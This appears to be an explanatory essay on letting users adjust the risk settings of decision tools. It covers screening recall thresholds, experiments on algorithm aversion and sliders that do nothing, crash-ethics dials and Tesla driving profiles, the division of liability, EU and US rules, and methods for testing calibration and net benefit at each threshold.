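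A designer can check for this by asking the reverse question: "If doctors decided not to recall 100 people with the same risk as you, how many cancers among them would you accept?" An answer of 5 implies a 5% threshold, which is consistent with an answer of 19 to the first question, while an answer of 1 implies a 1% threshold. If a patient answers 19 to the first question and 1 to the second, her threshold has a range of 1% to 5%. The tool should keep that range, because an average would make her preference look more precise than it is.

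A patient who already knows that her risk is 3% may answer the questionnaire in whatever way produces the advice she hopes for. Birch and colleagues therefore suggest giving it at the time of screening or earlier, before there is a result.

A saved answer can become outdated after a relative's diagnosis or a painful biopsy. The tool should show when the patient gave it and ask her to confirm it before each use. Birch and colleagues also want patients to be able to override their usual setting on a particular occasion. A patient who normally dislikes false alarms might decide that avoiding a missed cancer matters more this time. The override should expire after that decision, since otherwise a choice made in an unusually anxious week could affect her advice for years. In interviews by Wohn and colleagues, the same person sometimes found cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronizing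 in another, which supports limiting an override to one decision.

### Sliders, presets, questions and previews

The simplest controls differ mainly in how much they expect the user to understand:

| Control | What the user does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | Moves a marker between more misses and more false alarms | Quick, with many possible settings | Suggests more precision than most users have |
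| Named presets | Picks one of a few options | Suits coarse preferences and is easy to test | Names such as "cautious" can be ambiguous |
| Question and answer | Says how many false alarms are acceptable | Requires no knowledge of thresholds | The wording affects the answer |
| Preview | Sees the likely results before saving a change | Shows the trade-off | Needs accurate local data |

A slider that shows the threshold from 0% to 100% would work badly for cancer screening because almost all the useful settings would be crowded at one end. Moving it from 5% to 2% raises the number of false alarms treated as being as bad as one missed cancer from 19 to 49, while moving it the same distance from 50% to 47% raises that number only from 1 to about 1.1. A better slider would have evenly spaced stops for 9, 19, 49 and 99 false alarms, which would make it nearly the same as a set of presets.

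The control's labels should name both kinds of error, false alarms and missed cases. Patients can interpret "balanced" in opposite ways. They cannot do that with "Up to 19 false alarms for one more cancer found", so it is the better label even though it is longer.

A preview can use the hospital's own records to show what changing the setting would do. With the Dutch figures, it might read, "For every 10,000 mammogram readings, this setting would recall about 50 more women and find one or two more cancers." It should also show the patient whether the change would affect the advice she gets, which it often won't.

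Users could also describe the change they want in conversation. In *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems*, Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton (2026) gave eight people an email program for three days and let them modify it this way. The program proposed each change, and the user approved it before it took effect. People adapted the program to their own work, but some changes did not do what they intended, or hid messages they wanted to see. A request like "be more careful" would be especially risky in medicine because it doesn't specify which mistake to avoid. The tool should turn such a request into a specific number of false alarms and show the user a preview before saving the change.

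*How good is 85* notes that people often mind false positives and false negatives to different degrees, but the best setting may also depend on the user's skill. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI's recommendations to tell stalled blood vessels from flowing ones. They were better at recognizing flowing vessels, so they could easily reject false alarms, in which the AI flagged a flowing vessel as stalled. An AI that missed fewer stalled vessels but raised more false alarms therefore improved their accuracy.

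A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a doctor has a cost ratio of 19, rejects 80% of the tool's false alarms and wrongly rejects 10% of its correct ones. If checking an alarm costs almost nothing, and the doctor does not act without one, the tool should raise an alarm when

p ≥ 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9 × 19) ≈ 1.2%.

The doctor's threshold for action is still 5%, but the tool's alarm threshold should be much lower. A preview that counts only the tool's mistakes would make that lower threshold look worse than it is.

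### What happens when people can adjust a forecast

A control can have three effects that are easy to confuse. Users may like it, they may rely on the tool more, and they may get decisions that better fit their aims. Most of the research concerns the first two.

The best-known experiments are about *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to use a good but imperfect algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how well high school students had done on a math test, and paid them more for accurate predictions. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles,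 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount, 73% did.

In a second experiment with 816 people, how much they could adjust the model made little difference to whether they chose it. Of those who couldn't adjust it, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% of those who could adjust it by 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust it by only 2. In a further experiment, people were also more willing to use another person's predictions when they could adjust them (41%, compared with 21%), so the effect is not specific to algorithms.

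The third experiment, with 818 people, measured satisfaction and had two rounds. In the first, the researchers decided at random whether each person had to use the model unchanged, could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or could adjust it freely. Both groups that could make adjustments were more satisfied than the group that couldn't, and about equally so. But the people who could adjust it freely made larger errors than those who had to use the model unchanged. In the second round, participants chose their own method:

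| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.2 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.3 |
| Use only their own predictions | 24.5 |

The second round is weaker evidence than the first because the people who chose each method may have differed in ability. In both rounds, however, unlimited adjustment made the model's predictions less accurate. Adjustment helped mainly because it made people less likely to ignore the model altogether.

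Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the basic test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. They also showed half the participants charts of how the model used the weather, the time and the type of day. The option to adjust predictions by up to 50 bicycles raised the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9% and reduced the average error from 128 to 110 bicycles. People who could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100. The model's own error was about 80, lower than any group's average.

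The charts made much less difference. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, and the average errors were 109 and 116 bicycles, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy, so the charts may have helped a little. We can also infer little from this result about disclosing a risk setting, because the charts explained how the model made its predictions, and a patient who wants to know how a tool weighs missed cancers against false alarms needs different information.

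These experiments are hard to apply to risk settings mainly because the participants changed predictions. Each prediction had a correct answer, and everyone aimed to get as close to it as possible. The experiments therefore show that some control can make people use a tool more, but not that it gives people with different aims the decisions they want. Changing predictions would also be the wrong way to express a preference in medicine. A doctor who raises a patient's estimated cancer risk from 3% to 6% to get a recall recommendation leaves a false number in the patient's record. Lowering the threshold would produce the same recommendation without altering the probability.

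### Controls that do nothing

*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested a control closer to a risk setting. It was a slider for an email assistant that highlighted sentences that seemed to request a meeting. Users were told that one end of the slider meant fewer highlights but more missed requests, and the other end meant the reverse. In a first study, people who saw the slider rated their feeling of control at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for those who didn't, and 87% of those who saw it moved it from its starting position.

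In a second study, 325 people used the assistant to handle 20 emails. Both versions of the assistant classified half of the emails correctly, but one made eight false alarms and missed two meeting requests, while the other made two false alarms and missed eight requests. Participants rated the version with more false alarms as about 13 percentage points more accurate and were more willing to use it, although Kocielnik and colleagues had expected them to prefer fewer false alarms. The researchers suggest that participants preferred this version because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, while a missed request has to be found and scheduled by hand. The relative harm of the two errors therefore depends partly on the interface. If the assistant put meetings straight into the calendar, a false alarm would take more work to undo.

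Some participants in the second study also saw the slider. The researchers had assigned each person's version of the assistant at random, so moving the slider apparently didn't change the assistant's mistakes. It still seemed to reduce disappointment. Among people whose version missed more requests, willingness to use the assistant fell by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale without the slider and by 0.2 points with it. These groups had only 23 and 18 people, and the slider made no clear difference with the other version. Even so, someone who had asked for fewer misses could have received an assistant for which eight out of ten mistakes were missed requests, and been less dissatisfied with it than they would have been without the slider.

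*The Illusion of Control* reports a similar effect in social media feeds. People were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often held themselves responsible, even if the controls worked at random. That reaction could be harmful in medicine, where a patient who had set her own threshold might blame herself for a missed cancer when the real cause was the model's inaccurate probability.

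*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2020) disputes the general idea behind such findings. It argues that choosing among equivalent options is unlikely to make people think they control the outcome, and that people value choice because it lets them get something better or something they prefer. Both findings could be true, because the labels at each end of a slider give users a reason to believe that moving it will have an effect, which a choice between identical options doesn't.

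### Whether users get the decisions they want

Suppose a patient thinks a missed cancer is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, which implies a recall threshold of 2%, but she sets the threshold at 10% because that option is called "balanced". She may like having the choice and follow the tool's advice more willingly because of it. But if her risk is 3%, the tool will advise against a recall that her own weighting of the two errors justifies, so a tool with a fixed 2% threshold would have served her better.

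A satisfaction survey or a record of how often people follow the tool would not show whether the control reduces harm. To find out, a developer has to record users' cost ratios separately from the control, preferably with two versions of the recall question. The developer can then give some users the control and others the default, and use each person's own ratio to add up the harm from the decisions they get. If the harm is no lower with the control, its popularity is a poor reason to keep it.

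### Defaults for people who don't choose

Several of the autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted more control. One asked for a menu for entering personal information by hand, and another wanted separate modes for different purposes. Wohn and colleagues suggest a slider between comforting advice and encouragement to take opportunities, but they worry that it would shift the burden of the decision to people who came for help because they were unsure what they needed. A newly referred patient may be in the same position. If the tool won't give advice until she has chosen a cost ratio, she has another hard question to answer before she gets help with her original one.

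Many people will also never open the settings. Sreedhar and colleagues note that, in earlier research, people customized software mainly when they first set it up, when something went wrong or when their circumstances changed. By contrast, 87% of people moved the slider in an experiment that put it in front of them. For these reasons, the default setting will decide most cases. Birch and colleagues ask for a sensible default for patients who have no preference or would rather not state one.

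A developer can set the default from a survey of similar patients, but has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five patients would accept 9, 19, 19, 49 and 99 false alarms for one more cancer found. The average is 39, which gives a threshold of 2.5%. This method treats a false alarm as equally bad for all five, so the patient who answered 99 has a large influence. If the developer instead treats a missed cancer as equally bad for all five, and averages how bad each patient thinks a false alarm is by comparison, the threshold is about 4.7%. The median answer, 19, gives 5%. The median is the easiest to defend because it doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel, and one extreme answer can't move it far.

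The tool can then give advice based on the default and offer the recall question only to patients whose advice could change. If plausible answers range from 9 to 99, the thresholds range from 10% to 1%, so a patient with a risk of 0.3% or 20% doesn't need to answer. A patient with a risk of 3% has reason to consider the question, and her doctor can help. If she keeps the default, the record should show whether she considered the question and agreed with the default or never answered.

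## Limiting what users may change and assigning responsibility

The best reason to limit user control is that some settings put other people at risk, and this applies most clearly to vehicles. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to hurry raises the risk for pedestrians and other drivers too, and they gain nothing and have no say, whereas a patient who changes her recall threshold mostly bears the consequences herself.

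### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial that sets whose life a self-driving car favors when it can't avoid a crash. At one end, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, and at the other it always does the reverse. In the middle, every life counts equally.

Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a continuous dial. The passenger's life gets a weight x between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and picks the option with the smaller result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and driving on scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, driving on would score 0.28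 and the car would drive on, though an impartial car (x = 0.5) would still swerve.

This dial sets how much the passenger's life counts relative to the pedestrian's. At x = 0.95, it counts 19 times as much, so the car will accept the pedestrian's certain death to spare its passenger any risk of death above about 5%. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They leave it to each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they would hold both the manufacturer and the passenger liable if the dial permits an illegal choice. In their design, the car minimizes deaths regardless of the dial setting when only people outside it are in danger.

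Contissa and colleagues' case for the dial is partly legal. A human driver who kills a pedestrian to escape death may be able to plead necessity. That defense is doubtful for a programmer who wrote the same choice into the software, because the programmer was never in danger. If the passenger makes the choice, the defense may be available, although the passenger could still have to pay damages. The argument is weak on timing, because necessity requires a present danger and a passenger who sets the dial at home isn't in any. They answer that the passenger anticipated the danger when choosing the setting, but a court might not accept that, especially at 19 to 1.

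### One setting for everyone

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, also writing in 2017, argue instead that the state should require one setting for all cars, because personal settings would make everybody less safe, including the people who choose them. Bracanović quotes their rule in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

In *Autonomous cars*, Pan (2022) outlines an example with three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be the one who travels alone. If the cars meet and everyone in one of them must die, an impartial rule sacrifices the person alone, so one person dies. If all cars protect their own occupants, the people in either car may die, and the average is 1.5 deaths. This raises each person's risk of death from 1/3 to 1/2.

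To see why people would choose the selfish setting anyway, suppose that chance decides which of the two cars gets to act. A car with two people in it makes the same choice under both settings, so your setting matters only if you are alone. Your risk of dying is then:

| | The others choose impartial | The others choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You choose impartial | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| You choose selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

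The selfish setting lowers your own risk of death by 1/6 whatever the others do, but it adds 1/3 to the expected number of deaths among the other two. If all three people choose it, each faces a risk of 1/2, when it could have been 1/3. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the standard solution is a binding rule.

Surveys suggest that people feel this conflict. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites research in which 76% of participants wanted cars to save the most lives. On a scale up to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 if it protected them and their family and at 19 if it would sacrifice them.

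That reluctance is also a problem for the mandatory rule, because driverless cars can save lives only if people buy them. In a survey of people in the UK and Japan, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that every mandated setting attracted fewer buyers than a driverless car with no rule specified. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary accidents, personal settings could therefore save more lives overall than a mandatory rule, at least at first.

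Bracanović rejects both positions. A selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and a mandatory one lets the state use people in the same way. On this view, cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another.

### From crash dilemmas to driving style

A self-driving car needs a speed and a following distance even if it has no rule about whom to kill. Krügel argues that self-driving cars distribute risk among road users in regular traffic, explicitly or implicitly, and that rules such as "hit the brakes" do not avoid the ethical question. For example, a car that passes close to a cyclist lowers its passenger's risk from oncoming traffic but raises the cyclist's risk. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* acknowledges that crash dilemmas exaggerate the decisions cars will usually face, and calls for research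 on how aggressively cars should drive.

The prisoner's dilemma carries over only under certain conditions. Suppose that on each trip a fast driving style saves you time worth 5 points, adds 2 points to your own expected losses from crashes, and adds 4 to everyone else's. Your result is:

| | The others drive calmly | The others drive fast |
|---|---|---|
| You drive calmly | 0 | −4 |
| You drive fast | 3 | −1 |

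This has the same structure as before. But if your fast driving took only 1 point from the others, everyone would gain 2 points when everyone drove fast, and there would be no dilemma among drivers. If driving fast added 6 points to your own losses instead of 2, nobody would want to do it. The selfish setting in the crash example always protects the person who chooses it, whereas speeding in everyday traffic also endangers the driver, which discourages some people from doing it.

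People may also be less selfish when risks are small. In Krügel's representative survey in Germany, participants chose maneuvers in pictured traffic situations and were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit others. But their choices had no real consequences for them, and someone late for a flight may choose differently.

Clatterbuck and colleagues note that Chicago traffic sometimes moves 20 miles an hour over the speed limit. Driving much slower than the cars around you is dangerous, so cautious drivers speed as well. Unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma, they would be content to drive slowly if the others did. A limit that applies to every car would help them drive at the slower speed they prefer.

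Gogoll and Müller's argument is harder to apply to pedestrians. It works because each person could be in either car, so a rule that saves the most lives is in everyone's interest. A child who walks to school gets no benefit from fast cars. Even if all drivers preferred a fast driving style, the child would still have a reason to object, which a count of drivers' preferences would not include.

The argument about buyers is also weaker for driving style. Imagine a country that would have 100 road deaths a year if humans drove every car, and suppose that driverless cars halve the risk. If 60% of people use them with personal settings, there are 40 + 30 = 70 deaths. If a mandatory setting cuts use to 50%, there are 50 + 25 = 75. Selfish choices in rare crash dilemmas might raise the death rate of driverless cars by 1%, adding 0.3 deaths, so personal settings would still lead to fewer deaths.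 But driving style affects every mile, and if popular fast profiles raised that death rate by more than about 17%, personal settings would lead to more deaths than a mandatory one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how personal settings could be defensible for rare crashes and still do harm when they control everyday speed.

This supports common limits on the risk that cars pose to other people. Passengers can still choose a gentler or brisker ride within those limits.

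### Tesla's driving profiles

Paté-Cornell suggests that a passenger could set a car's risk aversion with a dashboard knob. She worries about liability if the car has an accident while the knob is set to a high risk tolerance. She also writes that the passenger is the one who takes the risk of riding in such a car, which leaves out the risk to people around it.

Tesla already lets drivers adjust its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) by choosing among profiles that differ in speed and assertiveness. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because some profiles could let them roll through all-way stop signs. According to Tesla's recall report, the cars did this only below 5.6 miles an hour and when they detected no other road users nearby. These limits still allowed drivers to choose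 something illegal, and Tesla removed the option with a software update.

In October 2025, Tesla introduced a driving profile called "Mad Max". SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025) reproduces the release note, which describes "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing "Hurry" profile. According to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*, Tesla had first used the name in 2018, before FSD was available. Engadget adds that soon after the new mode's release, there were reports of cars speeding and rolling through stop signs. Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* mentions cars going at least 15 miles an hour over the limit. In a 40-mile-an-hour zone, a car going that fast has nearly twice the energy in a collision that it would have at the limit. These anecdotes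 don't show how often cars using the profile break the law or whether it causes more crashes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about the profile. It added that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Tesla did not immediately comment, but reposted a description of Mad Max as the mode to use "if you are running late".

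NHTSA was already investigating FSD for traffic violations. It opened the case, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), on October 7, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. According to Shepardson, the case is based on 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of them, a car drove through a red light and then crashed. These incidents happened before the Mad Max release, so they aren't evidence about that profile.

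In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla how FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. The agency later gave the company until February 23 to submit some of its answers (NHTSA, 2026). By the fall of 2026, the complaints had spread to Tesla's driverless taxis. NHTSA opened a review on October 9 after receiving a petition that included three links to video footage (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes or injuries. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

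The statement about the person behind the wheel only partly settles who is responsible. A driver can be guilty of speeding while the manufacturer is also at fault for selling software that speeds. In the 2022 recall, for example, Tesla had to remove the rolling stops even though they depended on the driver's choice of profile. A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't driving, so if passengers could ask the taxi to hurry, somebody else would have to answer for its speed.

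### Dividing responsibility

In the second of their three papers on risk and AI agents, Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that an AI system usually acts together with several people, so responsibility depends on each person's role. They compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck while its driver was supposed to be supervising, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the other, a Google car hit a bus. The person inside had neither the duty nor the means to supervise the car, and Google accepted some responsibility.

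Their main example, which is more complicated, is a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. The car's software detected an object 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept reclassifying it. It warned the test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. At 39 miles an hour, the car covered about 11 feet in that time.

Uber had also turned off an automatic braking system that, according to federal investigators, would probably have prevented the crash. The test driver believed it was on. Uber's replacement delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms. This delay was a risk setting that reduced unnecessary stops but made the car brake later in real emergencies. At that speed, the car travelled 57 feet in one second. Investigators named the driver's distraction by a cell phone as the probable cause but also criticized Uber's safety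 culture. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this that a supervisor needs enough time to act and an accurate account of what the system will do. They also say developers should expect people to stop watching a system closely if it usually works. A company may be tempted to avoid liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last second, but approval means little if the user has no time to understand the plan.

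An adjustable setting could also tempt a company to add it mainly to shift blame to users. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect that developers whose systems closely copy users' attitudes to risk may bear less legal liability, though they would still be morally responsible for building tools that help people take harmful risks. The researchers recommend that developers publish each setting's track record, explain in advance who is responsible for what, and limit the attitudes to risk that users can select.

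A simple rule follows from these cases. People should answer for the choices they made, provided they knew what the choices would do and could have made different ones:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A user knowingly chose an illegal setting that the tool offered | The user for choosing it and the developer for offering it |
| A user chose a legal setting, but the preview understated its risk | The developer |
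| A hospital changed the threshold for all patients without checking the effect | The hospital |
| The system changed its own level of caution | The developer, unless the user had clear notice and enough time to intervene |
| A well-informed user chose a legal setting and only the user was harmed | Mostly the user |

Courts will not always divide liability this way, so a company should state its own division in the contract and explain it to users in plain words. But that contract can't take away a pedestrian's claim against the company or the user.

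### Four ways to limit the choice

The developer lets users choose only within a range of safe and legal settings. A breast screening program might let patients choose recall thresholds from 1% to 10%. A car might let passengers choose how sharply it accelerates but never let them exceed the speed limit.

The range of settings users can choose also needs a limit at the cautious end. Paté-Cornell writes that most accidents involving self-driving cars in mixed traffic are rear-end collisions caused by conventional vehicles, perhaps because of differences in speed. A car set to brake too readily could endanger the people behind it.

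Limiting each setting separately may not be enough. A one-second gap to the car in front might be acceptable in slow city traffic, and 70 miles an hour is acceptable on an open highway, but together they leave a gap of only about 100 feet. The developer should therefore also limit the estimated risk that the combined settings pose to other people.

**Settings that protect others.** Some settings should be locked because they protect people other than the user. Contissa and colleagues' dial, for example, has no effect when only outsiders are in danger. In a hospital, a patient with suspected tuberculosis could choose how readily to accept a biopsy, but should not be able to choose the threshold for isolation, because isolation protects other patients.

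A lock on a setting must also block indirect ways around it. If a car is allowed to speed in a medical emergency, some passengers will falsely claim to have one. A doctor who can't change the threshold but can edit the patient's estimated risk can still change the result.

A tool can let users change some settings freely, lock others, and require a second person's approval for the rest. A clinic could require approval for any change likely to cause more than one extra missed cancer per 1,000 patients. Raising the ADNEX cut-off from 6% to 50% would cause 44, so it would need approval. The approver should see the expected harm in advance, have time to refuse, and not be the person who benefits from the change. For a vehicle's settings, for example, a fleet safety manager would be a better approver than a passenger who wants to get home.

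The tool should keep a log of changes that records the old and new settings, who changed them and when, the software version, and what the preview showed. It should also mark changes that the system made itself. Without this log, nobody can tell after an accident whether the user's choice, the default or an automatic adjustment caused it. Because the log may reveal a patient's values or become evidence against a driver, users should know who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

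Charging users for settings that put others at risk can partly replace these limits. Contissa and colleagues expect higher insurance premiums for people who choose selfish settings. In the table on driving style, a charge of 4 points for each fast trip would equal the harm to others and turn the driver's gain of 3 into a loss of 1, so the driver would choose the calm style. Charging works best for damage that money can repair, because a rich passenger's willingness to pay more is a poor reason to let the car endanger a child.

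### Legal duties in the European Union

The closest thing to a general right to see and change a tool's settings applies to online feeds. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the programs that choose and rank what users see. This explanation must appear in plain language in the terms and conditions and include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the page where the ranking appears.

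Article 27 doesn't require platforms to create options they don't already have, but Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Most small companies are exempt from Article 27, and neither article covers a hospital's diagnostic tool or a car's driving style.

The EU's AI Act is more relevant to medicine and lending, but it gives rights mainly to the organizations that use a system. Article 13 requires providers of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring, to supply instructions that let those organizations interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and any system changes the provider planned from the start. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their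 output and stopping them.

Neither article mentions a cost ratio or gives a patient the right to choose one. A provider could still have difficulty complying if it hid a threshold that a hospital needed to interpret the output. The Act also gives providers a reason to define the range of settings early, because an organization that substantially changes a high-risk system in a way the provider did not plan for in the original assessment can take on the provider's legal duties.

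These duties do not apply yet because an amendment to the Act, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Cars have their own approval system, so Articles 13 and 14 do not apply to them directly.

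### Legal duties in the United States

American health-record rules have moved away from disclosure. The dropped rule on predictive tools in health-record software, mentioned in the section on disclosure, dated from 2024, and the health department proposed removing it in December 2025. The 31 facts it covered included each tool's intended use, training data and validation. These would have helped a hospital work out whether a tool's probabilities suited its own patients, though they did not include a cost ratio.

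Medical device rules affect how a developer adds an adjustable setting. A manufacturer that significantly changes a device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan.

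Suppose the FDA clears a mammography tool that lets hospitals choose a threshold from 1% to 10%. A hospital that moves from 5% to 2% is using the device as cleared. If the manufacturer later adds a 0.5% option, it is changing the device and may need a new review unless the plan already covers the change. A developer that expects users to disagree about the threshold should therefore test the full range and include it in the first application.

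## Testing the tool at every setting it offers

A hospital that has tested a tool at a 5% threshold doesn't know how well it works at 2%. Different patients lie near each threshold, and the model may be accurate about some and wrong about others. A developer who offers several thresholds therefore has to test each one. It makes sense to start with the checks that don't require patient outcomes, since they are easy to run and can expose faults that would make the other results meaningless.

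### Response and order

The *response* check tests whether the tool's behavior changes when the setting does. The tester runs the same cases at every setting, changes nothing else, and counts the decisions that differ. If the tool applies a threshold to a probability, the tester can work out in advance which decisions should change. Suppose 218 of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk between 2% and 10%. Moving the threshold from 2% to 10% should change the advice for those 218 and nobody else. If no decisions change, the control has no effect, like the email slider described earlier. The tester should use the same screen as the users, because the fault may lie between the slider and the model. For a language model, the tester should also repeat the runs at a single setting to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

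The *order* check tests whether more caution ever produces a riskier decision on the same case. For a model that can decline to answer, Moon divides this into two requirements. The share of questions answered must not rise as the confidence threshold rises, and the model must not answer a question that it declined at a lower threshold. The second requirement is stricter because the total can change in the right direction while some individual decisions change in the wrong one. Suppose a screening tool recalls 100 women at a 5% threshold and 120 at the more cautious threshold of 2%. The total has risen as it should, but if 15 of the original 100 are not among the 120, those 15 women have lost their recall because the tool was made more cautious.

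A tool that compares one fixed probability with an adjustable threshold always passes the order check, but a tool with a separate model for each setting can fail it, as can a language model given its threshold in the prompt. For a vehicle, the tester can compare single decisions only from identical starting positions, because a car on a more cautious setting soon reaches a different position. Over whole trips, the tester has to compare how often the vehicle collides at each setting. The simulated boat described earlier would have failed the check because it crashed most often at its most cautious setting.

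A tool must pass both checks, but it can pass them and still apply the wrong threshold. For example, a tool passes both if it applies a 10% threshold when the user picks 5% and a 5% threshold when the user picks 2%.

### Calibration near each threshold

The next check requires outcome data. For each pair of neighboring thresholds, the tester takes everyone whose predicted risk lies between them, because their advice depends on which of the two settings the user picks. The tester then adds up their predicted probabilities and compares the total with the number who were actually ill.

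Suppose 400 people have predicted risks between 2% and 5%, with an average of 3%, so the tool predicts that 12 of them are ill. If 25 are actually ill, the real rate is about 6%, and a user with a 5% threshold got the wrong advice for the group as a whole. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large.

A single calibration score for the whole tool is a poor substitute for testing it at every setting. Gopalan and colleagues explain that, in general, no finite sample is enough to estimate the best-known score, expected calibration error. But testers can estimate the error over ranges of predictions from a reasonable amount of data.

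The tester should repeat the check for groups of patients, but small groups give weak results. Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 2%, and the tester raises an alarm if five or more are ill. If the prediction is right, the tester has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the true risk is 6%, three times the prediction, the tester has a 28% chance of missing the problem.

People who choose a particular setting may also differ from everyone else. Women with a family history of cancer, for example, might choose the 2% threshold more often. If the model doesn't use family history, it will underestimate their risk, so the 2% setting could be well calibrated for women in general but not for those who choose it. A developer can check for this before release by asking validation study participants which setting they would choose, then measuring calibration separately for each group.

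### Net benefit

A calibrated tool can still be useless, so the developer must also check that using it is better than treating everyone alike. *Net benefit* measures this. If the tool flags TP ill people and FP healthy people out of n, then at threshold t

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

The factor t/(1 − t) is 1 divided by the cost ratio. At a 10% threshold, nine false positives therefore cancel out one true positive. Recalling nobody has a net benefit of zero.

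Take an invented validation set of 1,000 people, 50 of them ill:

| Threshold | Policy | Ill people recalled | Healthy people recalled | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Use the tool | 48 | 300 | 0.042 |
| 2% | Recall everyone | 50 | 950 | 0.031 |
| 10% | Use the tool | 40 | 90 | 0.030 |
| 10% | Recall everyone | 50 | 950 | −0.056 |

The tool passes at both thresholds. A false positive counts more than five times as heavily at 10%, so the fall from 0.042 to 0.030 doesn't mean the tool works less well there. Policies can be compared only at the same threshold.

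The figures also show how much users gain from being able to choose the setting. A user with a 10% threshold who had to use the 2% setting would get a net benefit of 0.015, half of what the right setting gives. A user with a 2% threshold who had to use the 10% setting would lose much less, getting 0.038 instead of 0.042.

A tester can run the same comparison without the formula. A tool is worse than recalling everyone if the people it leaves alone have an average risk above the threshold. It is worse than recalling nobody if the people it recalls have an average risk below the threshold. At the 2% setting, 2 of the 652 people left alone were ill, or 0.3%, so the tool was better than recalling everyone. At the 10% setting, 40 of the 130 people recalled were ill, or 31%, so it was better than recalling nobody. Even an omnipredictor needs this check, especially for rare diseases.

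### Decision curves and their critics

A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for the tool, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One was better at ranking patients by risk but was somewhat miscalibrated, so it was unclear which to use. The curves showed that neither model was better than giving every man a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait until their risk was that high before having one.

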